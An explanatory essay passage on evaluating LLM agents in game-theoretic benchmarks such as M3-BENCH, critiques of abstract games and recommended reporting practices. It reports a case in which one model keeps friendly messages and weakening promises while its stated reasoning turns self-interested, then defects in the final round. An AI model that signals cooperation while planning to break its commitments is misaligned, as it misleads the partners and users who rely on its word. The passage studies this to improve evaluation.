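A deployed agent usually does more than pick a letter. It writes messages, gives reasons and may work with the same partner for months. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's actions with its stated reasons and its messages. The study tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to hidden-role games such as Werewolf. Fixed rules score the actions, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores the reasons and messages.

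One of their cases is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1, both of which knew the number of rounds. Kimi K2 cooperated nine times and defected in the tenth. Its stated reasons changed earlier than its actions:

| Score out of 100 | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 95 | 93 | 12 |
| Concern for both players in its reasons | 88 | 71 | 28 |
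| Self-interest in its reasons | 34 | 63 | 94 |
| Cooperative tone of its messages | 91 | 86 | 61 |
| Strength of its commitments | 79 | 55 | 22 |

A test that stopped after nine rounds would have recorded perfect cooperation. The stated reasons showed earlier signs that cooperation might end, and the messages stayed friendly while the promises in them weakened. However, this is one selected episode, and a model's stated reasons may not have produced its choice. Xie and colleagues treat the scores as measures of stated reasoning only.

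Defection in the final round has been called opportunism, but it is also the best response when the last round is known. Whether it should worry a user depends on whether the real task has a last round that both sides can foresee.

Across all games, models built for long reasoning scored much higher for their reasons than for their messages. GPT-5 pro, for example, averaged 93 for reasons and 75 for messages. In the most complex group of games, Claude Opus 4.5's average scores for actions, reasons and messages range only from 84.7 to 86.8, while people's range from 77.5 to 84.7. Xie and colleagues report that people are far more consistent than models across these three scores, but their averages don't support this for the best models.

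Because the behaviour score is an average, very different players could get the same score. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it combines six measures, including cooperation, retaliation, forgiveness and the switching rate, and switching lowers the score. An agent that punishes one defection and then forgives gains points for both responses but loses some for changing its action.

### For and against abstract games

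Xie and colleagues argue that simple games make it easier to find causes. In an open-ended simulation, many things happen at once, so it is hard to tell why cooperation broke down. In a matrix game, the experimenter can change one feature at a time. The results can also be compared with decades of experiments with people. They concede that real interactions last longer, have more context and impose weaker rules. A business partner can renegotiate, complain or leave, which most of these games don't allow.

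Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, raise the more basic objection that cooperation and defection exist only among parties with something at stake. A language model learns to predict text, and it gains or loses nothing from the events it describes. They see the result of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues as a consequence of this. People adjust their cooperation to protect their own payoff, whereas a model with no payoff can copy the group's typical curve from text without following the rule that produced it.

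Their own experiment offers limited support. In it, 540 agents from three model families took supplies from a shared stock in groups of four for eight periods. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To survive, an agent therefore had to withdraw an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period. Thirteen of the 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in this condition went bankrupt after withdrawing slightly too little, 13.4 units on average.

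The prompt described a common resource that needed protection, but the software always granted requests in full and never let the stock collapse. One agent's restraint therefore could not help another, and the agents faced no real dilemma. Downes and colleagues disclose this flaw and interpret the bankruptcies as agents following the prompt's description instead of the payoffs. However, the agents had only that description to go by, so restraint alone was not a mistake. Going bankrupt probably was a mistake, since each agent could track its own balance. The experiment provides little evidence about how agents behave in social dilemmas.

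The argument that models have nothing at stake in a game matters most when researchers use them as substitutes for people, and less when they forecast how a deployed agent will behave. An agent that negotiates the sale of a real car has no money of its own at stake either. It acts on its instructions, as it does in a game, and its user bears the consequences.

The fourth premise's main weakness is that researchers seldom test it. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the models' strength in ten new games before any matches were played, then checked the predictions. Researchers could test cooperation the same way, by using a matrix game to predict how often an agent will keep its word in a simulated supply contract, then running the simulation. Such predictions could easily be wrong, since Claude Opus 4.5 stopped cooperating when Cobben and colleagues merely removed the story.

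### What a report needs so that others can check it

For readers to check whether a benchmark score supports a forecast, the report needs to include more than the score. The failures described above suggest what else to include.

- **Whole trajectories.** A report should publish every round of every game, with the exact prompts, the raw replies, the model version and the date. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their results because they had kept the raw replies. Shadarevian and colleagues list, for each model, how often their software had to replace an unreadable answer. The worst case was 0.33% of moves.
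- **Varied horizons and partners.** The same model should play games with a known last round and games with a stated chance of continuing. It should meet copies of itself, other models and programs with fixed strategies, because a cooperation rate from self-play can change completely in other company.
- **Best-response tests.** Researchers should report how much the model could have gained by playing differently. They can compute this exactly against a program, and estimate it against another model by trying deviations.
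- **Intervals over games.** Margins of error should come from resampling whole games, or whole groups where several agents play together. If the same agents meet again in later games, the researchers should resample those linked games together.

With this information, the claim about model M might read, "In 400 ten-round games between copies of M, with this prompt and a known last round, 50% of decisions were cooperative, with an interval from 45% to 55%. Half of the pairs cooperated in every round and the other half in none." This is narrower than the original claim, but a designer could act on it, starting with the pairs that never cooperated.
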